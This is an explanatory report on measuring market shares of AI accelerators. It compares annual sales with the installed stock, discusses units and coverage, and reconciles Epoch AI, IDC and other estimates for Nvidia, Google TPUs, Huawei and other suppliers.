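# Measuring shares of AI hardware: annual chip sales and the installed stock

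## What a share of AI hardware can measure

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium are in-house chips, designed mainly for the companies' own data centres. Developers use accelerators to train models and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. How much training and inference a company can do depends heavily on how many accelerators it can use, so researchers and governments want to know what share of the world's accelerators a given company or country has.

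A share of AI hardware can be a share of a flow or of a stock. A flow is what sellers deliver during a period, such as a quarter or a year. A stock is what exists at a date; for accelerators, the installed stock is the chips in place and working on that date. National accountants make the same distinction. The UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international standard for national accounts, defines stocks as economic value at a point in time and flows as changes in value over a period. It also requires the flows to account for every change between one stock measurement and the next. For chips, this means the stock at the end of a year equals the stock at its start, plus the chips that entered service during the year, minus those that left service.

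The unit of a raw quantity shows whether it is a flow or a stock, because flows are measured in chips per year and stocks in chips. A share divides one quantity by another of the same kind, so the unit cancels. "Seller A has 60% of AI chips" could therefore refer to last year's deliveries or to all the chips now running in data centres.

Analysts also use cumulative sales, meaning all chips sold since some starting date. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for statisticians, describes a stock of fixed assets as the accumulated flow of investment, corrected for retirement and loss of efficiency. Cumulative sales leave out these corrections, but they often replace the installed stock because they are much easier to estimate. For example, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, adds up the accelerators that the main suppliers have sold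 or delivered and presents the total as a picture of the global stock of AI computing power.

### Sellers, holders and users

Suppose Microsoft buys a GPU from Nvidia and rents it to OpenAI. Nvidia is the seller, the firm that supplies the chip. Microsoft is the holder, the firm that owns or controls it. OpenAI is the user, the firm whose work runs on it. The GPU counts toward Nvidia's share in a table of sellers, Microsoft's in a table of holders and OpenAI's in a table of users, and all three tables can be correct.

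One firm can also fill several of these roles. Google designs the TPU and keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centres, where it may run its own models on them or rent them to Anthropic, another AI developer. Google is not strictly a "seller" of the chips it keeps, but most counts of supply include such chips and credit them to the company that designed them.

The distinction between holding chips and using them matters most for companies that rent computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates who holds the world's accelerators, counts rented computing power as the cloud provider's. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore barely appear as holders, although both are among the largest users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use by five leading developers and puts OpenAI narrowly ahead at the end of 2025, by its median estimates. Google's share as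 a holder, by contrast, overstates the computing power available to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google's chips also serve its search and advertising products and its cloud customers.

An analyst measuring a country's share of AI hardware has to decide whether to count each chip toward the country where it is located or the country where its owner is headquartered. These can differ because a company may build data centres abroad.

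### Unit and coverage

A share of AI hardware can be measured in dollars, chips or computing power, and the results can differ. Suppose seller A delivers 40 chips at $30,000 each, and seller B delivers 60 slower chips at $10,000 each. A has 40% of the chips but 67% of the revenue. If A's chip is twice as fast as B's, A has 57% of the computing power. Published figures use other units too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also reports the electric power that the chips can draw, and some market researchers count whole servers.

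A seller's share also depends on which chips the analyst includes in the total. If a seller supplies 80 of the 100 accelerators sold on the open market, its share is 80%. If the analyst also counts 60 in-house chips delivered to Google, Amazon and others, the share falls to 50%, even though sales haven't changed. Databases differ in which chips they include. The hub page of *AI Chip Sales* names five suppliers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), while Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists a sixth, the Chinese firm Cambricon.

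For cumulative sales, coverage also depends on when each supplier's data begin. Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other suppliers. A simple sum over the whole database therefore includes Nvidia's chips from 2022 and 2023 but omits most of its rivals' chips from those years. This always overstates Nvidia's share, but only modestly, because the missing volumes are small compared with recent sales.

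A sentence or two is enough to specify a share well. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers, the operators of the biggest data centres, owned 71% of AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025. The accompanying note names the five (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and lists the makers whose chips are counted. It gives the unit as H100-equivalents, meaning computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. It also explains why the series begins in 2024, which is that the record of Google's TPUs goes back only to 2023.

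The market research firm TrendForce (2026) forecasts that servers built on ASICs, chips designed for a narrow range of tasks, will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. It ties the growth of this category to in-house chip development at cloud companies such as Google and Amazon. The forecast counts servers shipped over a year and sorts them by type of chip, whereas Epoch AI's 71% is a share of the computing power held at a given date, sorted by owner. Epoch AI's figure therefore includes the many Nvidia GPUs that the hyperscalers buy. Converting annual shipments to an installed stock would not make the two figures comparable, because they would still use different units and categories.

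### A cumulative share is an average of annual shares

When the seller, the unit and the coverage stay the same, annual and cumulative shares have an exact relation. Write V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ for the total volume that all sellers deliver in each of n years, and s₁, s₂, …, sₙ for one seller's share in each year. The seller's own deliveries in year t are sₜVₜ. Its cumulative share S is the sum of its own deliveries divided by the sum of everybody's:

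S = (s₁V₁ + s₂V₂ + … + sₙVₙ) / (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ)

A seller's cumulative share is the average of its annual shares, weighted by each year's total volume. For example, if a seller has 80%, 70% and 60% of the market in three successive years, and total volumes are 1, 3 and 9 million chips, it has delivered 0.8 + 2.1 + 5.4 = 8.3 million of 13 million chips, a cumulative share of 63.8%. With the same annual shares but equal volumes each year, its cumulative share would be 70%. Market growth brings the cumulative share closer to the latest annual share of 60%, because the last year accounts for 9 million of the 13 million chips.

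A cumulative share is an average of the annual shares, weighted by volume, so it must lie within their range. If this seller's annual shares are 80, 70 and 60%, no pattern of volumes can produce a cumulative share of 85%. A quoted share of 85% would mean that one of the other measurement choices had changed.

The weights have to be in the same unit as the shares, because revenue shares weighted by numbers of chips do not give a share of anything. The identity also holds for holders, with purchases in place of sales, as long as they keep what they buy. It does not hold for users, because a developer's access to computing power rises when it signs a rental contract and falls when the contract ends. Its share today is therefore not a sum of past purchases, and it can change sharply within a month even if no chip changes owner.

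### How large the gap can be

The three-year example generalises. Suppose that total volume grows by a factor g every year and that the seller loses d percentage points of share every year. Let V be the latest year's volume and s the seller's share of it. A year earlier the volume was V/g and the share s + d; two years earlier they were V/g² and s + 2d; and so on into the past. Put these into the identity, and V cancels:

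S = s + d × (1/g + 2/g² + 3/g³ + …) / (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …)

The series on top sums to g/(g−1)² and the series below to g/(g−1). Their ratio is 1/(g−1), which leaves

S − s = d/(g−1)

If a seller loses 10 points of share a year in a market that triples every year, its cumulative share is 10/2 = 5 points above its latest annual share. If it gains 10 points a year instead, its cumulative share is 5 points below its latest annual share.

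The term 1/(g−1) is the average age in years of all the chips sold so far, counting chips from the latest year as age zero. In a market that triples annually, the average chip is half a year old, so the cumulative share is roughly what the annual share was half a year ago. The table shows the result for three growth rates and a seller that loses 4 points a year.

| Yearly growth factor (g) | Latest year as part of cumulative sales | Latest two years as part of cumulative sales | Average age of chips (years) | Cumulative share minus latest annual share |
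| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 2 | 8 points |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 1 | 4 points |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 0.5 | 2 points |

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That puts the real market towards the bottom of this table, and the gap would be two-thirds of a year's loss of share.

The formula assumes steady growth, a long sales history and no retirement of old chips. In the three-year example the gap is 3.8 points instead of 5 because the sum leaves out earlier years, when the seller's share would have been higher still. Adding two earlier years of the same pattern (shares of 100 and 90%, on correspondingly smaller volumes) would bring the gap to 4.8. The pattern cannot extend further back, since no share exceeds 100%, but years that distant barely affect the gap in a fast-growing market. They matter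 more when growth is slow. As g approaches 1, the formula's result grows without limit, while the actual gap depends on the length of the record. With equal volumes over n years, the gap is d(n−1)/2, or 10 points for the three years in the example. Retirement mostly removes the oldest chips, so for a seller in steady decline it usually brings the share of the stock closer to the latest annual share.

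Real shares also change suddenly. Suppose the seller holds 80% for two years and then falls to 50% in the third, with volumes of 1, 3 and 9 million as before. Its cumulative share is 59.2%, more than 9 points above the latest annual figure, even though the market triples each year. When growth is uneven or a share has just changed suddenly, computing the weighted average directly is safer than using the formula.

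The gap between the cumulative share and the latest share is wider when the latest share covers a quarter rather than a year, because the quarter reflects more of the recent decline. With g = 3 and d = 10, spread evenly over the quarters, the cumulative share is 5 points above the latest year's share and 7.9 points above the latest quarter's.

### When two published shares disagree

The formula can also be used to check whether two published shares for the same seller differ because one measures annual sales and the other cumulative sales. This can explain the gap only if the seller has been losing share each year by the gap times (g−1). Suppose one source gives a seller 85% and another 60%. In a market that triples annually, the seller would need to lose 50 points of share a year to explain the gap, which it could not keep up for even two years. In a market that doubles annually, it would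 still need to lose 25 points a year.

A difference in coverage can easily produce the same gap. A seller that delivers 85 of the 100 chips on the open market has an 85% share, but its share falls to 60% if the total also includes 42 in-house chips. Switching from revenue to number of chips could lower the share by as much if the seller's chips cost far more than its rivals'. Fast growth brings annual and cumulative shares close together when the seller, unit and coverage stay fixed. A large gap between two published shares is therefore more likely to come from a difference in seller, unit or coverage than from the choice between annual and cumulative sales.

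A small gap between the two shares may come only from errors in the estimates. Most suppliers do not publish how many accelerators they sell, and Epoch AI reports that most of its 90% confidence intervals extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If an analyst estimates a seller's deliveries at 60 and knows that its rivals delivered 40, an error of up to that size in the 60 would put the seller's share anywhere from 50% to 69%. That 19-point range is much wider than the 5-point gap between the two bases in a market that triples every year.

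## Measuring a year's sales in dollars, chips and computing power

Calculating a supplier's share of a year's sales requires a figure for every supplier, but suppliers disclose different things. Nvidia publishes the quarterly revenue of its data-centre division, split into Compute and Networking, but does not regularly publish how many chips it sells. AMD reports its Instinct accelerators together with its server processors, and the best figure it has disclosed for Instinct alone is revenue of more than $5 billion in 2024. Google had no TPU sales to report up to 2025 because it kept the chips. The nearest public figure is in the accounts of Broadcom, the chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products. Amazon said in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean either delivered or already running. Cambricon is unusual in publishing the number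 of chips it sells. In 2025 it made 127,673 chips of all kinds and sold 117,436. Epoch AI collects these disclosures and fills the gaps with estimates.

### What analysts count

Market research firms also publish sales data, but many of them count servers rather than chips. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 61% During the Third Quarter of 2025* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2025) presents results from the server tracker of IDC, one of the largest such firms. The tracker measures the revenue of companies that sell servers, which came to $112.4 billion worldwide in that quarter. Servers with built-in GPUs brought in more than half of it. Dell had the largest share of any named vendor, at 8.3%, and contract manufacturers that sell directly to operators had 59.4%. Nvidia's share of accelerators can't be calculated from these figures, because the value of its chips is included in the revenue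 of Dell and the other server sellers. IDC also classes a server as non-accelerated if the buyer bought the accelerators separately and installed them, so the accelerated category excludes those chips. IDC publishes the totals and the vendor ranking, but only subscribers can use the detailed database.

Other firms count chips or their value, but differ in what they include. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) puts the market for AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for its main suppliers add up to about $50 billion for the same quarter. TechInsights includes some general-purpose processors (CPUs), which may explain part of the difference. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024 but did not separate Trainium2 chips from older, weaker models. TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation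 with Patent Spike* puts growth in TPU shipments at more than 40% for 2026, but calculating a share also requires the number of chips in 2025.

For Huawei, Epoch AI relies entirely on outside analysts, whose estimates vary widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 units of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's newer accelerator. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000, and Bloomberg reported about 300,000. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 for all Ascend chips combined, but that figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on 600,000 of the 910C and 200,000 of the older 910B, mainly because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail than the others.

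The resulting database, *AI Chip Sales*, aims to count chips that suppliers have delivered and are ready to install. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon. The database leaves out gaming GPUs, Nvidia's lower-grade L40, the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft, Intel's Gaudi and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI judges that the makers it omits account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The data are free, and so is the code behind the Nvidia, AMD and TPU estimates, so this is the only one of these sources that outsiders can check line by line.

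### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI's model for Nvidia starts from Compute revenue. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Compute brought in $102.3 billion of the data-centre division's $115.3 billion. Compute revenue includes a little software and cloud income, so the model counts 95 to 99% of it as hardware sales.

The model then splits each quarter's revenue by chip. Nvidia gives no consistent breakdown, but its executives often describe the mix when they present results. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, brought in roughly 80% of the revenue in 2023 and 2024. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, brought in about a third in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% in the next. Chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export controls on China (the A800, H800 and H20) brought in around 15% while they could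 be legally exported.

Dividing the revenue from each chip model by its average price gives the number sold. Prices are the least reliable input, because Nvidia sells some GPUs singly and others inside complete servers or racks. Most Blackwell chips go into the NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of them. SemiAnalysis puts the rack's price at $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, and the bank HSBC puts it at about $36,000. Part of this price covers networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately, and server makers supply some of the other parts. Epoch AI therefore uses $33,000 to $42,000 for the rack version of the B200. For the H100 and H200, it uses $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024 and slightly less in 2025.

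For example, Nvidia reported about $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025. At $37,000 per chip, that is about 297,000 chips, or between 262,000 and 333,000 across the price range. To convert fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, the model assumes that Nvidia sells at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. This quarter began in late October, so roughly two-thirds of the chips, or about 200,000, belong to 2024. That is consistent with Epoch AI's table, which lists 201,000 B200s for the last calendar quarter of 2024.

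### Checking the model against Nvidia's own count

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. The model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its total is 2% below Huang's, but its Blackwell figure is 15% too low.

Epoch AI suggests that the model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. It also suggests that the model's Blackwell prices may be slightly too high, or that customers may have bought more of the cheaper variants than the model assumes, so the same revenue bought more chips. Reassigning revenue from Hopper to Blackwell cannot close the gap alone. If the 300,000 surplus Hopper chips cost about $28,000 each, their $8.4 billion would buy a little over 200,000 Blackwell chips at the model's average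 price of $39,000. That would bring Blackwell to about 2.75 million. Reaching 3 million would also require prices about 8% lower, which is well within the model's range.

The agreement on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted its total partly to match Nvidia's. Huang also gave Hopper revenue as $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, whereas Epoch AI's allocation comes to about $126 billion. At $25,000 per chip, Epoch AI's figure would mean about 5 million chips, a million more than Huang disclosed. Epoch AI set its recent Hopper prices somewhat higher, partly because of this disclosure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a similar adjustment in January 2026, after a code fix had pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's. The Blackwell comparison is a better test of the method, and its 15% error is small for a company that publishes no regular unit sales.

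Huang's Blackwell figure also needs converting. His slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted each die, a single piece of silicon, as a GPU. Customers buy and install a package of two dies as one Blackwell GPU, so his figure equals 3 million packages. By his count, an NVL72 rack holds 144 GPUs instead of 72. Adding his 6 million to 4 million Hopper chips, which have one die each, gives 10 million "GPUs", although Nvidia had shipped 7 million packages.

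The double count can distort a market share considerably. In the first three quarters of 2025, Nvidia sold about 3.3 million of the 7 million accelerators that the main suppliers delivered, or 47%. About 2.1 million of those 3.3 million were Blackwell chips, and counting each Blackwell twice raises Nvidia's share to 59%. The same mistake distorts figures for computing power even more, because the B200's rating of about 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e) already covers both dies.

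### Nvidia's and Google's shares of 2025 sales

The quarterly table that Epoch AI produced in January 2026 is complete for the first nine months of 2025, but its Amazon figures need correcting. In March 2026, after Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI cut its estimate of all Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The table below uses the revised timeline of 450,000 chips in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second, with half of the 650,000 in the third quarter. It omits Cambricon; including it would lower Nvidia's share by less than one percentage point in any unit.

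| Supplier, January to September 2025 | Dollars | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | $104.3 billion (79%) | 3.28 million (47%) | 5.97 million (65%) |
| Google TPU | $8.9 billion (7%) | 2.07 million (29%) | 1.86 million (20%) |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $3.1 billion (2%) | 0.78 million (11%) | 0.52 million (6%) |
| Huawei Ascend | $11.3 billion (9%) | 0.60 million (9%) | 0.40 million (4%) |
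| AMD Instinct | $4.7 billion (4%) | 0.31 million (4%) | 0.47 million (5%) |

Every column covers the same year, suppliers and sales, but Nvidia has 79% of the dollars and 47% of the chips, a difference of 32 points. The TPU's share ranges from 7% to 29% depending on the unit. The choice between annual and cumulative sales has a smaller effect, usually a few points in a market growing this fast, as shown in the previous section.

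The dollar column is the number of chips multiplied by a fixed price for each model, so it does not exactly match company revenue. It is close for Nvidia, which reported $111.0 billion of Compute revenue from February to October 2025.

Google's dollar share is low largely because it buys its TPUs through Broadcom, whose gross margin on them is probably lower than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPU spending from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 fiscal year, about 65% of it ($13 billion) from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for around 90% of those. This estimate and a second one, based on the growth of Google's capital spending, put Google's TPU bill for 2025 at about $12 billion to $13 billion. To estimate the price of each TPU, Epoch AI estimates what it costs to make and adds Broadcom's gross margin, probably about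 60%. At that margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. At 75%, roughly Nvidia's company-wide margin, it would sell for $4,000.

Two chips from 2025 show the effect. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Google's TPU v6e about $1,750. Per H100e, that is about $2,500 for the B200 and $1,900 for the TPU, so the Nvidia chip costs a third more to make for the same computing power. But in Epoch AI's price data, a buyer pays $14,600 per H100e for the B200 and $4,400 for the TPU, more than three times as much. Nvidia's price also covers some other parts of the rack, but most of the difference is margin. If Google had paid Nvidia's average price for the same computing power, its TPUs would have cost $32.5 billion in those nine months, and their share of dollars would have been 21% instead of 7%.

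A dollar share therefore measures revenue. It overstates the computing power delivered by suppliers with high margins and understates that of companies that design their own chips. It can also change because of prices alone. Google's TPUs are now reaching outside buyers such as Anthropic, and Epoch AI plans to value TPUs at the average price across all customers. If outside buyers pay more than Google does, the TPU's dollar share will rise even with the same number of chips.

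Shares of computing power are sensitive to assumptions about which chips a supplier sold. When Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates in January 2026, it assumed that Google had switched to newer chips sooner. Estimated TPU spending rose by 3% and the number of chips by 5%, but computing power rose by 36%. The Amazon revision affected chip counts more. With the old Trainium2 figures, Nvidia's share of chips in the table would be 43%, four percentage points lower.

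### What published shares divide by

Published figures for Nvidia's share range from about 60% to over 90%. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) states that one firm supplies 86% of AI accelerators. Futurum Intelligence's *Q1 2025 Data Center Semiconductor Spot Check Report* puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at more than 90%. Epoch AI puts its share of total computing power at over 60%.

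| Published figure | Source | Unit | Chips in the total | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 86% | Akimitsu | Not stated | "AI accelerators", with no list | 2025 |
| Over 90% | Futurum Intelligence | Not stated | GPUs only; custom chips form a separate market | First quarter of 2025 |
| Over 60% | Epoch AI | H100e | GPUs and in-house chips of the main suppliers | Cumulative since 2022 |

The last two figures are consistent. If the total includes only Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's data for the first quarter of 2025 give Nvidia 91% of the chips, 91% of the computing power and 95% of the dollars. Adding Google, Amazon and Huawei lowers Nvidia's share of computing power to between 60% and 70%. Futurum Intelligence gives Broadcom nearly 80% of the custom accelerator market and Marvell, another chip design company, 15%. Broadcom's 80% and Nvidia's 90% are shares of different totals, so they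 can't be added or compared.

Akimitsu's 86% is harder to interpret because the paper attributes it to analyst estimates for 2025 without specifying the unit or which sellers the total includes. Removing Google and Amazon from the nine-month table gives Nvidia 87% of the dollars, so the 86% could be a revenue share among companies that sell chips to others, but this is only a guess based on the similar numbers. Citing 86% as Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power would overstate that share by about 20 percentage points, based on Epoch AI's data.

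The figure of over 60% is the only cumulative one in the table. Nvidia's share of the computing power sold in the first nine months of 2025 was also over 60%, at 65%, so a reader who mistook the cumulative figure for an annual share would be only slightly wrong.

### China in 2025

In China, even the order of the leading suppliers depends on the unit. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reports IDC data, reviewed by Reuters, showing that about 4 million AI accelerator cards were shipped there in 2025. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards, or 55%. Chinese makers together shipped 1.65 million, or 41%, and AMD shipped 160,000. Among the Chinese makers, Huawei led with 812,000 cards, about a fifth of the market. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head followed with 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each.

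IDC's figures for Huawei and Cambricon are close to Epoch AI's, which are about 800,000 and 110,000, but the two sources differ widely on Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 533,000 H20s in 2025, a quarter of IDC's count, and tracks no other Nvidia model made for China in that year. The most likely reason for the gap is that Epoch AI counts only Nvidia's flagship data-centre chips, while IDC's "accelerator cards" may include lower-grade ones. This is a guess, because the published account of IDC's data does not list the models.

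Huawei can still be China's leading source of AI computing power, because its chips have much higher peak rates than the H20. To test that claim on both bases, the table uses the same Epoch AI data to compare Huawei with Nvidia's three China models, the A800, H800 and H20.

| H100e | Huawei | Nvidia's China models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sold in 2024 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Sold in 2025 | 528,000 | 80,000 |
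| Cumulative sales to end of 2024 | 180,000 | 299,000 |
| Cumulative sales to end of 2025 | 708,000 | 378,000 |

Huawei narrowly led Nvidia in annual sales in China in 2024 and was far ahead in 2025. Nvidia still led in cumulative sales at the end of 2024, but Huawei overtook it in the second quarter of 2025. A claim in early 2025 that Huawei was China's leading source would therefore have been true only for annual sales. The same claim in 2026 is true by either measure, so readers can't tell from the wording alone which one the writer meant.

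The 2024 lead is too small to rely on, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei that year runs from 130,000 to 240,000 H100e. Huawei's 2025 lead is much more secure. Even if all of IDC's 2.2 million Nvidia cards were used for AI and each matched an H20, at 0.15 H100e, they would supply 330,000 H100e, compared with about 536,000 from Huawei's 812,000 cards. Nvidia's cards would need to average 0.24 H100e to match Huawei's total.

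The cumulative comparison is less complete. It leaves out the A100s that Chinese companies bought before the controls of October 2022, the Ascend chips that Huawei sold before 2024, and any restricted Nvidia chips that reached China through resellers. About 130,000 B200s would be enough to close the gap at the end of 2025. Bernstein's estimates of market share, which Li reports in *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*, put Huawei and Nvidia roughly level.

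### Sales in 2026

In an insight of 4 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments had grown by about 65% from the previous quarter in number of chips but had doubled in computing power, because Broadcom was shipping more powerful models.

The contrast is greater over a full year. For the third quarter of 2025, the January table lists 781,000 TPUs, with a combined computing power of 0.8 million H100e. TPU shipments hardly grew in a year by number of chips, but grew 2.5-fold by computing power. The two estimates come from different versions of the model, so the exact growth rates are uncertain, but no plausible revision would make the two rates match.

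The whole market has also been growing at about this 2.5-fold rate. If that continued through the year, the TPU's share of computing power sold was still close to its third-quarter 2025 level of about 21%. The share could be nearer 25% if the insight uses Broadcom's fiscal quarters. Broadcom's fiscal third quarter ended around the start of August, so the right comparison would then be with May to July 2025, when TPU shipments were smaller.

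Broadcom's revenue provides a rough check on the figure of 800,000 chips. TIKR, an investment research site, reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in that fiscal quarter. If custom accelerators still make up 65 to 70% of this, they brought in $11 billion to $12 billion. At Epoch AI's price of $12,000 per TPU v7, 800,000 chips would cost $9.6 billion, or 82 to 88% of the custom accelerator revenue. The remaining 12 to 18% is a plausible share for Broadcom's other customers.

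Analysts will find it harder to repeat the calculation for later quarters. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are all increasing, and that Broadcom expects AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion next quarter. So the assumption that 90% of Broadcom's custom accelerators are Google's may soon stop being true. The TPU's average price is also uncertain, because CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of a new model, the TPU 8i, during the third quarter.

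Nvidia was between chip generations over the same period. According to Epoch AI, the company has started shipping Rubin, Blackwell's successor, but had recorded no Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Growth in the computing power sold may have slowed as a result, although the slowdown is not statistically significant. Any share for mid-2026 therefore compares Google's newest TPUs with Nvidia's outgoing generation. Nvidia's share of computing power could recover once it records Rubin sales, even if it sells no more chips than before.

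### Common errors in sales figures

Nvidia's fiscal year 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so it roughly matches calendar 2024. Someone who mistook it for calendar 2025 would put that year's Compute revenue at $102.3 billion, but Nvidia earned more than that from February to October 2025 alone. Epoch AI spreads fiscal quarters evenly over calendar quarters, which leaves a smaller error. When sales are growing, this method places some chips in an earlier quarter than the one in which Nvidia sold them.

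Counting servers is a poor substitute for counting chips, because a server may hold eight accelerators and an NVL72 rack holds 72. A supplier's share of servers equals its share of chips only if every supplier's servers hold the same number of chips on average. The two counts are easy to confuse, even within one document. The title of Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) refers to shipments of custom chips, but its summary applies the tripling to shipments of servers that contain them.

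Production figures include unsold inventory. Cambricon made 9% more chips in 2025 than it sold, so its production figure would overstate its sales by that much. Forecasts of output at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, also include chips that will be sold later, because finished chips have to go into servers before delivery. Makers may never sell some of what they produce. AMD took an $800 million charge in the second quarter of 2025 after new US controls stopped exports of the accelerator it had designed for China.

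Including networking revenue inflates estimates of chip sales more for Broadcom than for Nvidia. From February to October 2025, Nvidia's data-centre division earned $131.4 billion, 18% more than its Compute revenue. Dividing the larger figure by the price of a GPU would overstate the number of chips by 18%. Broadcom's $20 billion of AI revenue is more than 50% above the $13 billion it earned from custom accelerators, because the rest came from networking. An analyst who uses the unadjusted totals for both companies would therefore overstate custom chips' share of sales.

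## Building the installed stock from past sales

No one has a complete count of the accelerators running in the world's data centres, so analysts estimate the installed stock from past sales. Statisticians estimate a country's stock of machines and vehicles in a similar way, using the perpetual inventory method. This method adds up purchases over many years and subtracts assets that have reached the end of their service lives. The OECD calls it the most widely used way to measure fixed assets.

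### The perpetual inventory method for chips

The OECD manual works through an example with 16 years of purchases of one kind of asset. It converts every purchase to the prices of year 16, so that amounts from different years can be added. It then multiplies each year's purchases by the proportion still in service, which is 100% for year 16, 84% for year 8 and 0.6% for year 1. The surviving assets are worth 11,174. Without subtracting retired assets, the total would be 16,153, or 45% more.

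The difference is this large because purchases in the example hardly grow, so much of the total comes from early years. Sales of AI chips have grown so fast that chips sold in 2025 provide about two-thirds of the computing power in that year's total. Few of those chips can have worn out yet, so leaving out retirements causes a much smaller error than in the example. Fast growth makes the deployment lag (the time between a chip's sale and its first use) more important, because many of the chips are so new that they may not be installed yet.

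With a lag and retirements, the stock of chips is:

K(t) = N(t−L) × s(0) + N(t−L−1) × s(1) + N(t−L−2) × s(2) + …

K(t) is the computing power in service at the end of quarter t, and N(q) is the computing power that suppliers sold in quarter q, both in H100e. L is the deployment lag in quarters. The survival rate s(k) is the proportion of chips still running k quarters after they entered service, so s(0) is 1. The formula groups chips by quarter of sale rather than by year of sale (annual vintages) because deployment lags last months. Counting in H100e replaces the OECD's conversion to common prices.

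If chips never retire, every survival rate is 1, and the stock equals cumulative sales through L quarters earlier. If there is also no lag, the stock equals cumulative sales to date.

The sum should also go back far enough to include every chip still in service, but Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022. Epoch AI separately estimates that the Nvidia GPUs in data centres at the end of 2021 were equivalent to about 330,000 H100s, less than 2% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Even if Google's TPUs had provided the same amount of computing power, the chips missing from the sales data would add only about 3% to the total.

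### What Epoch AI's two estimates include

Epoch AI's headline total of world AI compute adds up past chip sales without adjusting for deployment lag or retirements. Epoch AI argues that retirements have little effect while deployments are growing so fast, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Its estimate for Nvidia comes closer to the full method.

| | World total from AI Chip Sales | Installed stock of Nvidia GPUs |
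| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers | Main suppliers, including in-house chips | Nvidia only |
| Deployment lag | None | Three months |
| Retirement | None | Average life of five years |
| Peak rate used | 8-bit operations | 16-bit operations |
| Latest data | Updated through 2026 | End of 2024 |

Epoch AI starts its Nvidia estimate with the company's data-centre revenue, which it moves forward by three months. It divides the revenue among chip models according to their share of spending in a dataset of known clusters (groups of accelerators that work together). It then divides each model's revenue by its price, which it assumes falls by 30% a year, to get the number of chips. Finally, it multiplies that number by the chip's peak rate and removes the chips that have probably failed. The estimate for late 2024 is about 3.9 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 3.6 million to 4.7 million.

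The sales database gives nearly the same answer once the lag and the missing early chips are included. In the January 2026 table, Nvidia's sales from 2022 to September 2024 come to 3.45 million H100e. With a one-quarter lag, those chips were running at the end of 2024. Adding the 330,000 from before 2022 gives 3.8 million, without subtracting any retirements.

The two calculations agree less well on older chips. The A100 and its relatives account for about 0.8 million H100e in the Nvidia estimate and 0.5 million in the sum from the sales database. Both calculations also rely on Nvidia's revenue, so they could share an error in how much of that revenue came from chips. Their agreement is still useful evidence, because the two methods divide the revenue among chip models in different ways.

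### World totals since January 2026

Epoch AI put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e when it launched the sales database. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to 8 January 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave a total of about 20 million.

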